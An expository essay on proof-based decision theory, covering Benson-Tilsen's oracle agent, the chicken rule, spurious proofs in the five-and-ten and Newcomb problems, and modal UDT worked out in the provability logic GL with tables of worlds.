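The agent recorded fᵢ because PA proves "A = i → U = fᵢ". PA can check that proof, so it also proves that the agent records fᵢ for action i. The four-line argument still works with this fact in place of line 2. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take k, the agent records fₖ for k and fᵢ for i, and so doesn't take k. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A ≠ k", and by soundness the agent doesn't take k.

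It remains to show that only one action is safe. The agent always takes some action, so at least one is safe. Let k be safe, and let i be any other action. If i is above k, then k dominates it from below, so i is not safe from below. If i is below k, then i doesn't dominate k even though k is above it, so i is not safe from above. So k is the only safe action, and the agent takes it.

### Finding the safe action

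Benson-Tilsen gives a faster procedure than checking every action against the definitions. He says that action k defeats action i if k dominates i, or if k is above i and i doesn't dominate k. Of any two actions, exactly one defeats the other, and an action is safe if it defeats all the rest. He shows that defeat is transitive, so if k defeats j and j defeats i, then k defeats i. A single pass through the actions is therefore enough to find a safe one. One compares action 1 with action 2, keeps the one that defeats the other, compares that with action 3, and so on.

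Take four actions with these outcomes:

| Action | True outcome | First-tested outcome | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Action 1 is above action 2, but action 2 dominates it, since 7 and 9 both outrank 3, and so defeats it. Action 3 is below action 2 and can't dominate it, because 4 doesn't outrank 9, so action 3 doesn't defeat action 2. Action 4 pays more than action 2, but action 2 defeats it because 7 and 9 both outrank its first-tested outcome of 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 7, although two other actions pay more.

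The last column of the table gives the same answer. Benson-Tilsen doesn't put it this way, but his definitions are equivalent to scoring each action by the lower of its true and first-tested outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest score, and if scores tie, it takes the higher-numbered action.

To see why, suppose that k defeats i. If k dominates i, then uₖ and fₖ both outrank fᵢ, which is at least as high as the score of i. If instead k is above i and i doesn't dominate k, then uₖ outranks uᵢ, and fₖ outranks at least one of uᵢ and fᵢ. In either case uₖ and fₖ both outrank the score of i, so the score of k does too. Checking whether one action defeats another is therefore the same as comparing their scores, which also explains why defeat is transitive.

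If an action's list begins with an outcome that is too low, that outcome becomes the action's score, but if the first outcome is too high, the score is still the true outcome and the agent treats the action correctly. A recorded value that is too high tends to make the agent take the action, and if the agent took it, PA would have proved something false. A value that is too low makes the agent not take the action, so the implication behind the value stays true.

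The agent also has a guaranteed minimum payoff. It takes the action with the highest score, and that action pays at least its score. In the example above, the agent was sure to get at least 7.

### Nine search orders for the five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10. If the possible outcomes are 0, 5 and 10, each list can begin with any of the three, which gives nine pairs of first-tested outcomes. The table shows what the agent does with each pair and what it has recorded for each action when it chooses.

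| First-tested (f₁, f₂) | Scores | Recorded for action 1 | Recorded for action 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (0, 5) | 0 and 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (0, 10) | 0 and 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (5, 0) | 5 and 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (5, 5) | 5 and 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| (5, 10) | 5 and 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| (10, 0) | 5 and 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (10, 5) | 5 and 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| (10, 10) | 5 and 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

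The agent takes the 5 with only two of the nine orders, (5, 0) and (10, 0). In both, only the list for the better action begins with 0.

The derivation in the last section doesn't cover the pair (10, 0), because it needed PA to prove that the agent records 5 for the action that pays 5. Here the agent asks the oracle about 10 first, and PA can't prove that the oracle returns no. But by the first lemma, PA can prove that the agent records either 5 or 10 for that action. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 2, the agent records 0 for action 2, and both 5 and 10 outrank 0. Löb's theorem then applies, and the agent takes the action that pays 5.

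With (0, 0) the agent chooses correctly but records a wrong value for the action it rejects. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1. The agent then records 0 for action 1, and either 0 or 10 for action 2. It takes action 2 in both cases, since a tie goes to the higher-numbered action. So PA proves that if "A ≠ 1" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves "A ≠ 1". The agent therefore records 0 for action 1, which would have yielded 5. It records the correct value of 10 for action 2 and takes that action.

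This success depends on the arbitrary numbering of the actions. If action 1 paid 10 and action 2 paid 5, both scores would still be 0, the tie would go to action 2, and the agent would take the 5. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if one-boxing is action 1, two-boxing is action 2, and both lists begin with 0. The scores tie and the agent takes both boxes, for a payoff of 1,000. If both lists begin with 1,001,000 instead, the scores are the true payoffs of 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the agent takes one box.

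The wrong value can also be too high. With (10, 10) the agent records 10 for both actions, because PA can prove that it takes action 2 whichever value it records for action 1. The agent still takes action 2, since the inflated value only ties with the value for action 2 and the tie goes to action 2. Seven orders lead to the 10, and in four of them the agent has recorded an outcome for action 1 that action 1 would not have produced. An observer who sees the agent take the 10 therefore can't conclude that it evaluated both actions correctly.

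### What someone outside can predict

No computer could run this agent, but predicting its behavior requires only the true outcome and the first-tested outcome of each action, and one fewer comparison than there are actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the paper in *New report*, which describes the result as an algorithm that predicts how such agents behave.

PA itself is sometimes unable to prove the prediction. With the order (10, 5), the agent would take action 1 only if it recorded 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. To do that, it would need a proof that it doesn't take action 1 and a proof that it doesn't take action 2. But PA also proves that the agent takes one of the two, so the agent could take action 1 only if PA were inconsistent. Conversely, if PA were inconsistent, the oracle would return yes to every question, and the agent would take action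 1. So the agent takes the 10 if and only if PA is consistent, and since PA can't prove its own consistency, it can't prove that the agent takes the 10.

The theorem relies on the soundness of PA, which PA can't prove. An observer outside the model who is willing to trust PA can therefore use the theorem to work out the agent's choice in advance, but the agent can't.

An agent whose action is easy to predict may still choose badly. Whoever writes the lists can make it take any action whose true outcome is above the lowest possible one, by putting that true outcome first in the action's list and the lowest outcome first in every other list. In the example with four actions, suppose the lowest possible outcome is 0. If the lists for actions 1, 2 and 4 begin with 0 and the list for action 3 begins with 4, the agent takes action 3 and gets 4, although it could have got 10.

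One also cannot infer much from the order without knowing the payoffs. When both lists began with 0, the agent took the better action under one numbering of the five-and-ten problem and the worse action under the other. Benson-Tilsen asks which outcomes, if tested first, guarantee the best action whatever the payoffs are, and finds essentially only one choice.

### How much depends on transparency

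Transparency is a strong assumption, and the theorem relies on it. Without it, PA might prove no outcome for some action. With an infinite list, the agent would then keep asking the oracle forever and never act. With a finite list, it would reach the end with no outcome recorded for that action, so the rule for choosing would not cover it. The theorem depends on the agent taking some action, so it would no longer apply.

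The first lemma also depends on transparency. In the example with the list 0, 20, 15, the agent couldn't record 20 because PA also proved the true outcome, and the two theorems together implied that the agent doesn't take the action. If PA couldn't prove the true outcome, it might prove that the action leads to 20 without proving that the agent doesn't take it. The agent would then record 20, which is neither the true outcome nor the first-tested one. Two numbers for each action would no longer be enough to predict the choice, because the rest of the list would matter again.

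Soares and Fallenstein point out that PA may well be too weak to find the proofs an agent needs if other agents in its environment are searching for proofs about what it will do. This excludes many of the multi-agent situations for which updateless decision theory seemed most promising. The agent can still handle copies and predictors, as Newcomb's problem shows, provided that PA can prove what they do given the agent's action.

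Even in a transparent universe, the agent may stop its search before it asks about the correct theorem, as it does with the order (5, 0).

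## Must the agent contradict every proof about its own action?

The chicken rule prevents spurious proofs by keeping PA from proving that the agent won't take a particular action. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* first asks the oracle, for each action in a fixed order, whether PA proves that the agent won't take it. If the answer is yes, the agent takes that action at once. It looks for payoffs only if every answer is no.

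Slepnev calls this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. He credits the rule to Nesov, who recalls in a comment that he first worded it this way in April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity."

### Why the rule works

Suppose PA proved "A ≠ a" for at least one action a. The agent would take the first such action it checked, and PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so this can't happen. The oracle therefore answers no for every action, and the rule never applies.

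The rule still has an effect. PA can prove two different payoffs for an action only if it also proves that the agent doesn't take that action. PA doesn't prove this about any of this agent's actions, so it proves at most one payoff for each. In a transparent universe, that payoff is the true one. The agent therefore records the true payoff of every action and takes the action with the highest payoff, whatever the order of its lists.

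A commenter under Slepnev's post objected that this argument undermines itself, because any system that proves that the agent takes one box also proves that it doesn't take two, which should trigger the rule and make the system unsound. This is correct for PA, the system the agent uses, and PA can't prove which action the agent takes. But someone analysing the agent from outside can use a stronger system, such as the usual axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. A proof in that system doesn't trigger the rule, because the agent asks only about proofs in PA.

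### How far the agent has to trust PA

Slepnev first wrote that a proof of "A ≠ a" would make the agent's system inconsistent. After a commenter objected, he changed this to "unsound". Consistency is enough to rule out such a proof for the action the agent checks first, but not for the others.

Suppose the agent checks action 1 and then action 2, and PA proves "A ≠ 1". Then PA also proves □(A ≠ 1), because PA proves of each of its theorems that it is provable. From the agent's code, PA proves that if □(A ≠ 1), the agent takes action 1. So PA proves both "A = 1" and "A ≠ 1", which is impossible if PA is consistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that □(A ≠ 1) implies □⊥.

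The same argument doesn't work for action 2, because the agent gets to that check only if the oracle has answered no about action 1. Commenters under the post worked out what happens instead:

1. Suppose PA proves "A ≠ 2". Then it also proves □(A ≠ 2).
2. PA proves that if □(A ≠ 2), the agent takes action 2 unless the rule has already made it take action 1.
3. So PA proves that the rule fires for action 1, which means that PA proves □(A ≠ 1).
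4. PA therefore proves □⊥.

A consistent system can prove □⊥, the false statement that a proof of a contradiction exists, without proving a contradiction itself. Ruling this case out requires assuming that PA proves no false statement of the form "a proof exists". That assumption also covers any further actions. For a third action, the same reasoning ends with PA proving □□⊥, which is also false.

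Without this assumption, the agent can go wrong. Suppose it uses PA with □⊥ as an extra axiom, a system that is consistent but not sound. The system proves that it is inconsistent, so it proves that the oracle answers yes to every question, that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that "A ≠ 2". When the agent runs, the oracle correctly answers no about action 1 and yes about action 2, and the agent takes action 2 without checking any payoffs. If action 2 is taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the agent gets 1,000.

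### The same effect from the search order

Benson-Tilsen's agent has no chicken rule, but the right search order has the same effect. Suppose every list begins with an outcome, written ∞, that is higher than any an action could produce. Because PA can prove the true outcome of action i, it can prove "A = i → U = ∞" only if it can also prove "A ≠ i". The agent's first check on each action therefore gives the same result as the chicken rule's check.

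If the oracle ever answered yes, the agent would record ∞ for that action. It would then take an action for which it had recorded ∞ and receive something less, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The oracle must therefore always answer no, and the agent records only true outcomes. The scores from the last section give the same result, because the lower of an action's true and first-tested outcomes is then always the true one.

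If there is a greatest possible outcome, it can replace ∞. PA may then prove something about the agent's action without the agent contradicting it. In the five-and-ten problem with the order (10, 10), for example, a spurious proof made the agent record 10 for the worse action, but the agent still took the better one. So an agent can choose well without contradicting every proof about its action, as long as a proof of "I won't do a" can never make action a look worse than it is.

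### Is this the only order that always works?

Benson-Tilsen asks which outcomes, if tested first, guarantee the best action when one knows the actions and the possible outcomes but not which action leads to which outcome. His corollary gives two answers. The lists of outcomes to test can all begin with ∞, or they can all begin with the least upper bound of the possible outcomes, which is the greatest outcome if there is one. He concludes that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee success.

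For the proof, let i be the action whose first-tested outcome, fᵢ, ranks lowest, and suppose that some possible outcome y ranks higher than fᵢ. Another action k might yield y. Then k's true and first-tested outcomes both outrank fᵢ, so k dominates i and the agent never takes i. But i might yield much more than y. For example, suppose payoffs can be any whole number and the lists for actions 1 and 2 begin with 100 and 50. If action 1 yields 60 and action 2 yields 1,000, the scores are 60 and 50, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 60.

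The proof assumes that action i can yield more than y. If y is the greatest possible outcome, i can't, and the agent loses nothing by rejecting i. The following check is not in Benson-Tilsen's paper, but it uses only his safety criterion, expressed as scores. Suppose there are two actions, the possible outcomes are 0, 5 and 10, and the lists begin with 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. According to the corollary, this order should fail for some payoffs.

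| True payoffs (u₁, u₂) | Scores | Action taken | Payoff received | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 0 and 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 10) | 0 and 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| (5, 0) | 5 and 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (5, 5) | 5 and 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| (5, 10) | 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| (10, 0) | 10 and 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| (10, 5) | 10 and 5 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| (10, 10) | 10 and 5 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

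The agent takes a best action in all nine cases, so the corollary is too strong when there is a greatest outcome. The agent comes closest to failing in the case (5, 10), where the scores tie and it gets 10 only because ties go to the higher-numbered action. The order fails if the two first-tested outcomes are swapped. With payoffs of 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, both scores are then 5, so the agent takes action 2.

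The exception is small, since only two of the nine possible pairs of first-tested outcomes, (10, 10) and (10, 5), always lead to a best action. The same holds for any number of actions when there is a greatest and a second-greatest outcome. Every list has to begin with the greatest, except that the highest-numbered action's list may begin with the second-greatest. If any list began with a lower outcome, another action could yield an outcome between that one and the greatest, which would keep the agent from the greatest outcome. If a lower-numbered action's list began with the second-greatest outcome, that action could lose a tie to one that really yields that outcome. When there is no greatest outcome, Benson-Tilsen's proof works as written.

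Even then, "only" applies just to agents that record one outcome for each action and compare them, and to a guarantee that covers all possible payoffs. Many other orders work for particular payoffs. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, seven of the nine orders worked.

### Knowledge the agent can't have

Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with the chicken rule, partly because the agent seems to deliberately undermine its self-knowledge. The agent also loses knowledge about its surroundings. In Newcomb's problem, PA can't prove that the opaque box holds a million, because it could then also prove that the agent takes one box. But the agent can still prove the conditional facts it needs for its choice, such as that taking one box yields a million or that a copy of it will act as it does.

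A commenter under Slepnev's post asks what happens if the agent watches a copy of itself act in exactly the same situation, which would seem to let it prove what it is about to do. The chicken rule doesn't allow this. If the agent's axioms contained a record that implied its own action, the agent would do something else, and the axioms would be unsound. The agent can therefore learn a great deal about the world, but not a set of truths that implies its own action.

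Another proposal in the same discussion is to drop the rule and have the agent ignore any action that PA proves it won't take, then choose the best of the rest. Nesov replied that the agent might then never consider some of its actions. If PA proved that the agent takes a certain action, the agent would take it regardless of the payoffs. He called this fatalist decision-making, since the agent tries to work out what it will do under the laws of nature instead of what it should do.

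The proposal doesn't say what the agent does if PA rules out every action, so suppose that the agent then takes a fixed fallback action. If PA proved that the agent takes the fallback, PA would also rule out every other action. The agent would then take the fallback, either because it was the only action left or because no action was left. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent takes the fallback. The agent therefore takes it, however low its utility.

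Nesov thought there were probably other ways to get the chicken rule's guarantees. Benson-Tilsen treats his results as small evidence that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit what they know about themselves. He sees this as a reason to study logical uncertainty, where an agent has not yet deduced everything that follows from what it knows.

### Would the agent delete the rule?

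Benson-Tilsen also says it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the rule. Although the rule never fires, it affects what PA can prove about the agent, and so which payoffs the agent finds. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the list for taking the 5 begins with 5 and the list for taking the 10 begins with 0. The agent then takes the 10 if it has the rule and the 5 if it doesn't.

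So keeping the rule is better here, but the agent may not be able to prove that. PA proves that the edited agent takes the 5, but it can't prove that the unedited agent takes the 10, because a proof of that would trigger the rule. An agent that decides whether to keep the rule by searching for proofs in PA could therefore find the payoff of deleting it but not the payoff of keeping it. Its decision would then depend on how its code handles a missing proof.

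### What the agent imagines when it considers another action

With the chicken rule in place, PA never proves that the agent won't take an action a. Adding "the agent takes a" to PA as an axiom therefore produces no contradiction, even if the agent will do something else. This seems to provide the consistent description that counterfactual reasoning needs of what would happen if the agent acted differently, although the worlds described are very strange.

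A model of PA is any structure in which the axioms of PA hold. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, and non-standard models contain extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. PA proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in every model of PA. If PA is consistent, □⊥ is false for the ordinary numbers but true in some non-standard models, where an extra element meets PA's definition of a proof of a contradiction. That element doesn't correspond to any proof someone could write down.

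A proof of "A = a → U = u" means that U returns u in every model in which the agent takes a. If a is worse than another action in a transparent universe, all those models are non-standard. The agent takes a in them only because the chicken rule fires, so each of these models contains a "proof" that the agent won't take a. If a is the first action the agent checks, PA is inconsistent in all of them.

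In the ordinary five-and-ten problem this does no harm, since each action has the same payoff in every model. But suppose that taking the 10 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays 0. Taking the 5 always pays 5. An agent that really takes the 10, such as a program that just returns 10, gets 10, because PA can't have proved that it wouldn't.

The agent with the chicken rule takes the 5. To see why, let X be the statement "if the agent takes the 10, then PA proves that it doesn't".

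1. Suppose PA proves X. Then PA also proves "A = 10 → U = 0", from X and the code of U.
2. Suppose further that the agent takes the 10 although PA doesn't prove that it won't. Then the chicken rule didn't fire, and the agent compared payoffs. It had recorded 5 for taking the 5 and, by line 1, 0 for taking the 10. It would have taken the 5, which contradicts the supposition.
3. So if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can prove this implication, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

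PA therefore proves that taking the 10 pays 0. The agent records that value and takes the 5. The proved statement is true, since the agent doesn't take the 10. But it describes only models in which the agent takes the 10 because of the chicken rule, and in exactly those models the 10 pays nothing.

This example doesn't contradict Benson-Tilsen's results, because the universe isn't transparent. The payoff depends only on the action, but PA can't prove the true payoff of taking the 10. An agent with suitable stronger axioms can avoid the trap, though someone could then build a similar trap for the stronger system. The example is troubling because PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, as it does when everything works, so the agent has no sign of a problem.

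### Judging a program that always returns "Low"

The chicken rule protects an agent only when the agent reasons about itself. It doesn't prevent a best-first search from reporting Med as the best action for the program that always returns "Low", even though High yields more utility.

With the rule added, the search would find a PA proof that the program never returns Med and immediately report Med. If it checked High first, it would report High for an equally bad reason. Neither report leads to a contradiction, because the program returns Low whatever the search recommends. The proof that the rule works relies on the agent doing what the search recommends, as it does when it evaluates its own actions.

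In their 2014 paper, Soares and Fallenstein want a decision theory to do more than guide the agent that uses it, though one could argue that this is all it has to do. They want a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent in it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. The search succeeds when it analyses itself, but they call this "self-referential trickery", and it doesn't help by this standard. Their 2015 paper again describes the search's failure when it analyses other programs as troubling.

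Soares and Fallenstein also doubt that the question about this program makes sense. It is unclear what it would mean for a program that can only return "Low" to choose High, or how complex an algorithm must be to count as an agent. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count.

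## Why does searching from the best outcome downwards work?

An agent that searches from the best outcome downwards doesn't need a chicken rule. It acts on a single proof of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome", and then takes that action. This makes the "if" part true, so in a sound system the outcome follows. The agent that took the 5 in the five-and-ten problem also relied on a proof about taking the 10, whose "if" part was false because it didn't take the 10.

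*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2017) described such an agent in provability logic, a small formal language for statements about what PA can prove. The forum dates the post to 2017, but Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* already recommended the approach in November 2014. In a comment, Slepnev noted that the agent no longer used the chicken rule and that he couldn't remember why he had needed it. Fallenstein replied that the older model looked for only one payoff per action.

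### Provability logic

The formulas of provability logic consist of variables, the always-true statement ⊤, the contradiction ⊥, the usual "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then", and the box. Logicians call the system GL, after Gödel and Löb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists its axioms:

- every tautology of ordinary logic, such as "p or not p"
- □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y)
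- □(□X → X) → □X

There are two rules. We can infer Y from X and X → Y, and if X is a theorem, so is □X. The last axiom is Löb's theorem in symbols. We can derive □X → □□X from the axioms and rules.

GL has no numbers and no quantifiers such as "for every", so it is much simpler than PA. Yet Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves it for every way of replacing the variables with statements of arithmetic. A computer program can decide whether any formula is a theorem of GL, which no program can do for PA.

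GL handles self-reference through fixed points. Suppose we want a statement p such that p ↔ A(p), where ↔ means "if and only if" and A(p) is a formula containing p. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if p occurs in A(p) only inside boxes, there is a formula B that does not contain p such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). B is called a fixed point of A(p), and GL proves that any two fixed points of A(p) are equivalent.

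The condition about boxes is needed to exclude equations like p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution, and p ↔ p, which every statement solves. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use GL to study programs that reason about each other's code. They point out that an earlier method, in which each program's action depends directly on the other's output, often yields several solutions or none, and so doesn't determine what the programs do.

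### Checking a formula world by world

One can use a table to find the answer for a formula without variables. The method uses a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each world, "and", "or" and "not" work as usual, and □X is true if X is true in every lower-numbered world.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so □X is true there for every X, including ⊥. This world represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. In world 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false in world 0.

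PA proves a formula without variables exactly when the formula is true in every world. The formula is true of the ordinary numbers exactly when it is true in all worlds from some point on. (Models of GL can also branch, but without variables only a world's height matters, so one chain is enough.)

Take the statement p for which p ↔ ¬□p, so that p is true exactly when PA doesn't prove it.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
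|---|---|---|---|
| □p | true | false | false |
| p | false | true | true |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true |

In world 0, □p is automatically true, so p is false. Because p is false in world 0, □p is false in every higher world, so p is true there. p has the same values as ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, so ¬□⊥ is the fixed point. It is true because it holds from world 1 onwards, but PA can't prove it because it fails in world 0.

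The table also shows why there is only one solution. When p occurs only inside boxes, its value in each world depends only on the worlds below, so one can fill in the table from left to right without ever having a choice.

### An agent and a universe as a pair of formulas

Slepnev starts with an agent that either performs some action or doesn't, and that wants one particular outcome. Let A say that it performs the action and O that the outcome occurs. The agent acts exactly when PA proves that acting brings the outcome:

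A ↔ □(A → O)

A second formula describes the universe by stating how O depends on A. Each formula refers to the other, but substituting the universe's formula for O leaves an equation in A alone, in which A appears only inside the box. Slepnev solves it for four universes.

| Universe | Solution for A | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| O is always true | ⊤ | The agent acts and the outcome occurs |
| O is always false | □⊥ | The agent doesn't act and the outcome doesn't occur |
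| O ↔ A | ⊤ | The agent acts and the outcome occurs |
| O ↔ ¬A | □⊥ | The agent doesn't act and the outcome occurs |

The agent gets the outcome wherever that is possible. When O ↔ ¬A, however, it succeeds without a proof. It finds no proof that acting brings about the outcome, so it doesn't act, and not acting happens to bring it about.

In a comment under the post, Fallenstein extended this to any finite number of actions and outcomes. A decision theory becomes a list of formulas, one for each action, in which every reference to actions and outcomes is inside a box. A decision problem becomes a list of formulas, one for each outcome, without that restriction. The two differ because the universe can run the agent, while the agent can only reason about the universe. The fixed-point theorem also applies to several formulas at once, so every such pair of lists has exactly one solution.

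The solution is also unique for statements of arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues show that if PA proves that two statements satisfy the same equation of this kind, it also proves them equivalent. The details of the agent's program therefore don't matter, as long as PA can prove that the program satisfies the agent's formulas.

### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is the best-first search written as formulas of GL. As a program with a provability oracle, it looks like this:

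```
for each outcome u, from best to worst:
    for each action a, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "A = a → U = u":  take a and stop
take the default action
```

In Slepnev's wording, the agent first finds every provable pair of an action and an outcome, then takes the action from the pair with the best outcome. The loop that searches from the best outcome downwards chooses the same action if both versions break ties in the same way, because it reaches that pair before any other provable pair.

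With two actions and two outcomes, the whole program fits into one formula. Let A say that the agent takes the action it tests first, so that ¬A says it takes the other one, and let O be the better outcome. The agent asks about A → O, ¬A → O, A → ¬O and ¬A → ¬O, in that order. If the default is the other action, the agent's formula is:

A ↔ □(A → O) or (□(A → ¬O) and not □(¬A → O))

The agent takes the first-tested action if that action provably brings the better outcome. It also takes the first-tested action if that action provably brings the worse outcome and the other action doesn't provably bring the better one.

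No computer could run this agent, but a computer can work out what the agent does in any universe that GL can describe. The calculation always ends because each of the oracle's answers can change only once, from yes to no, as one moves up the chain of worlds. Two of the people who wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* also wrote a program that checks their results for such agents.

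### The five-and-ten problem in both orders

In the five-and-ten problem, the better outcome is a payoff of 10, and it occurs exactly when the agent takes the 10.

Suppose the agent tests taking the 5 first. A then says that it takes the 5, and the universe's formula is O ↔ ¬A. The statement A → O becomes A → ¬A, which amounts to ¬A. The statement ¬A → O becomes ¬A → ¬A, which PA always proves, so the part of the agent's formula after "or" is false. What remains is:

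A ↔ □¬A

Now let p be ¬A, the statement that the agent takes the 10. The equation becomes p ↔ ¬□p, and its solution is again ¬□⊥. So the agent takes the 10 if and only if PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so the agent does take the 10, but PA can't prove that it does.

The agent first asks the oracle whether PA proves that taking the 5 pays 10. PA could prove this only by proving that the agent doesn't take the 5. The oracle answers no, but PA can't prove that it does, because PA can't prove that anything is unprovable. The agent then asks whether PA proves that taking the 10 pays 10, gets a yes, and takes the 10.

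If the agent tests taking the 10 first, A is the statement that it takes the 10, and the universe's formula is O ↔ A. The agent first checks whether PA proves A → A. This check succeeds in every world, so A is true in every world, and PA proves that the agent takes the 10.

| Action tested first | World 0 | World 1 and above | What the agent does | Can PA prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 5 | takes the 5 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 | no |
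| Take the 10 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 | yes |

In this problem, the order in which the agent tests actions changes what PA can prove about the agent, but not what the agent does. In any transparent universe, where PA can prove the true payoff of every action, the agent takes the best action whatever the order. If several actions tie for best, it takes whichever of them it tests first.

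In other universes, the order can also change which action the agent takes. Suppose action 2 always yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 5 if it isn't. An agent that tests action 2 first takes action 2 in world 0, the only world where action 1 would yield 5. PA can therefore prove "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10", and the agent takes action 1. An agent that tests action 1 first takes action 1 in world 0 and gets 5 there, so PA can't prove that statement. This agent ends up taking action 2 and getting 5.

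World 0 also shows that PA can never prove that modal UDT takes any action other than the first one it tests. PA can prove that if PA were inconsistent, the oracle would answer yes to the first question and the agent would take the first action it tests. So if PA also proved that the agent takes a different action, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

### The chicken rule inside the search

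Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action a. A false statement implies anything, so PA also proves that taking a leads to the best outcome. The agent searches for proofs about the best outcome before any other, so it takes a unless it first finds a proof that another action leads to that outcome.

The agent can't take a, because PA would then have proved something false. So some action tested earlier must provably lead to the best outcome. The agent takes that action and, since PA is sound, gets the best outcome.

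Demski pointed out this implicit chicken rule in a comment. Fallenstein recalled learning of the idea from Will Sawin, who had credited it to Slepnev.

Slepnev's post originally claimed that PA can't prove spurious implications about this agent. Fallenstein found a counterexample in the five-and-ten problem. If the agent tests taking the 10 first, PA proves that it takes the 10, and therefore that taking the 5 would yield 10. This spurious implication does no harm, because the agent already has the best outcome. Fallenstein wrote that the correct claim is that the agent either obtains the best possible outcome or finds no spurious implications. Slepnev agreed, and the post now says only that such implications never lead to a worse outcome.

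PA may prove what modal UDT does as long as the agent gets the best outcome. The agent therefore gives up less self-knowledge than one with an explicit chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen's complaint about the explicit rule applies less strongly to modal UDT.

### What the agent is sure to get

Modal UDT gets the best outcome that PA proves will follow from a particular action. Call that outcome u. The oracle answers no to every question about better outcomes, so the search reaches u and stops at the first action a for which PA proves "A = a → U = u". The agent takes a, so A = a is true. The implication is also true because PA is sound, so the universe returns u.

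Slepnev illustrates this with an agent that sets two switches and gets what it wants only if the first is on and the second is off. PA proves that this setting works, so the agent will choose some setting that provably works. It can't choose any of the other three, because it would first need a proof that the setting works, and choosing it would make that proof's conclusion false. The agent doesn't need to know what the other settings lead to, and it doesn't matter if PA proves absurd things about them.

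The search has to start from the best outcome because an agent that worked upwards from the worst would soon prove that taking the 5 yields 5, and would take it. That proof isn't spurious, but it doesn't rule out a better outcome, so the agent has no reason to stop searching.

In a transparent universe, the best provable outcome is also the best available one, so modal UDT chooses correctly regardless of the order of its actions. An agent that records one outcome per action and then compares those outcomes is guaranteed to choose correctly only if its lists begin with suitably high outcomes.

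Outside transparent universes, the best provable outcome may be worse than the best available one. In the last section's trap, taking the 5 pays 5, and taking the 10 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays 0. Suppose modal UDT tests taking the 10 first. In world 0 the agent takes the 10, but PA proves everything there, so the 10 pays 0. This rules out a proof that taking the 10 pays 10. In world 1 the agent takes the 5 and gets 5, which rules out a proof that taking the 5 pays 10. The best provable outcome is therefore 5, from taking the 5, so the agent takes the 5, even though a program that always returns 10 would get 10.

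### When PA proves nothing about any action

If the oracle answers no to every question, modal UDT takes its default action. Slepnev lets the programmer choose any action as the default, and the agent's guarantee doesn't cover it.

The following universe is artificial, but it shows that the default can decide the payoff. There are two actions, and the universe pays as follows:

- If □□⊥ is true, both actions pay 5.
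- If □□⊥ is false but □□□□⊥ is true, both actions pay 10.
- If both statements are false, action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 5.

PA is sound, so both statements are false and action 1 is better. But PA can't prove that they are false. On the chain, □□⊥ is true only in worlds 0 and 1, and □□□□⊥ only in worlds 0 to 3. Suppose the agent tests action 1 before action 2 for each payoff.

| World | First question with a yes | Action | Payoff | Statement that this refutes |
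|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does action 1 pay 10? | 1 | 5 | Action 1 pays 10 |
| 1 | Does action 2 pay 10? | 2 | 5 | Action 2 pays 10 |
| 2 | Does action 1 pay 5? | 1 | 10 | Action 1 pays 5 |
| 3 | Does action 2 pay 5? | 2 | 10 | Action 2 pays 5 |
| 4 and above | none | default | 10 for action 1, 5 for action 2 | |

In world 1, for example, the oracle returns yes for "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 10" because the agent doesn't take action 2 in world 0, the only lower world. The agent then takes action 2 and gets 5, so the statement is false in world 1 and the oracle returns no for it in every higher world. By world 4, the agent has no provable statements left.

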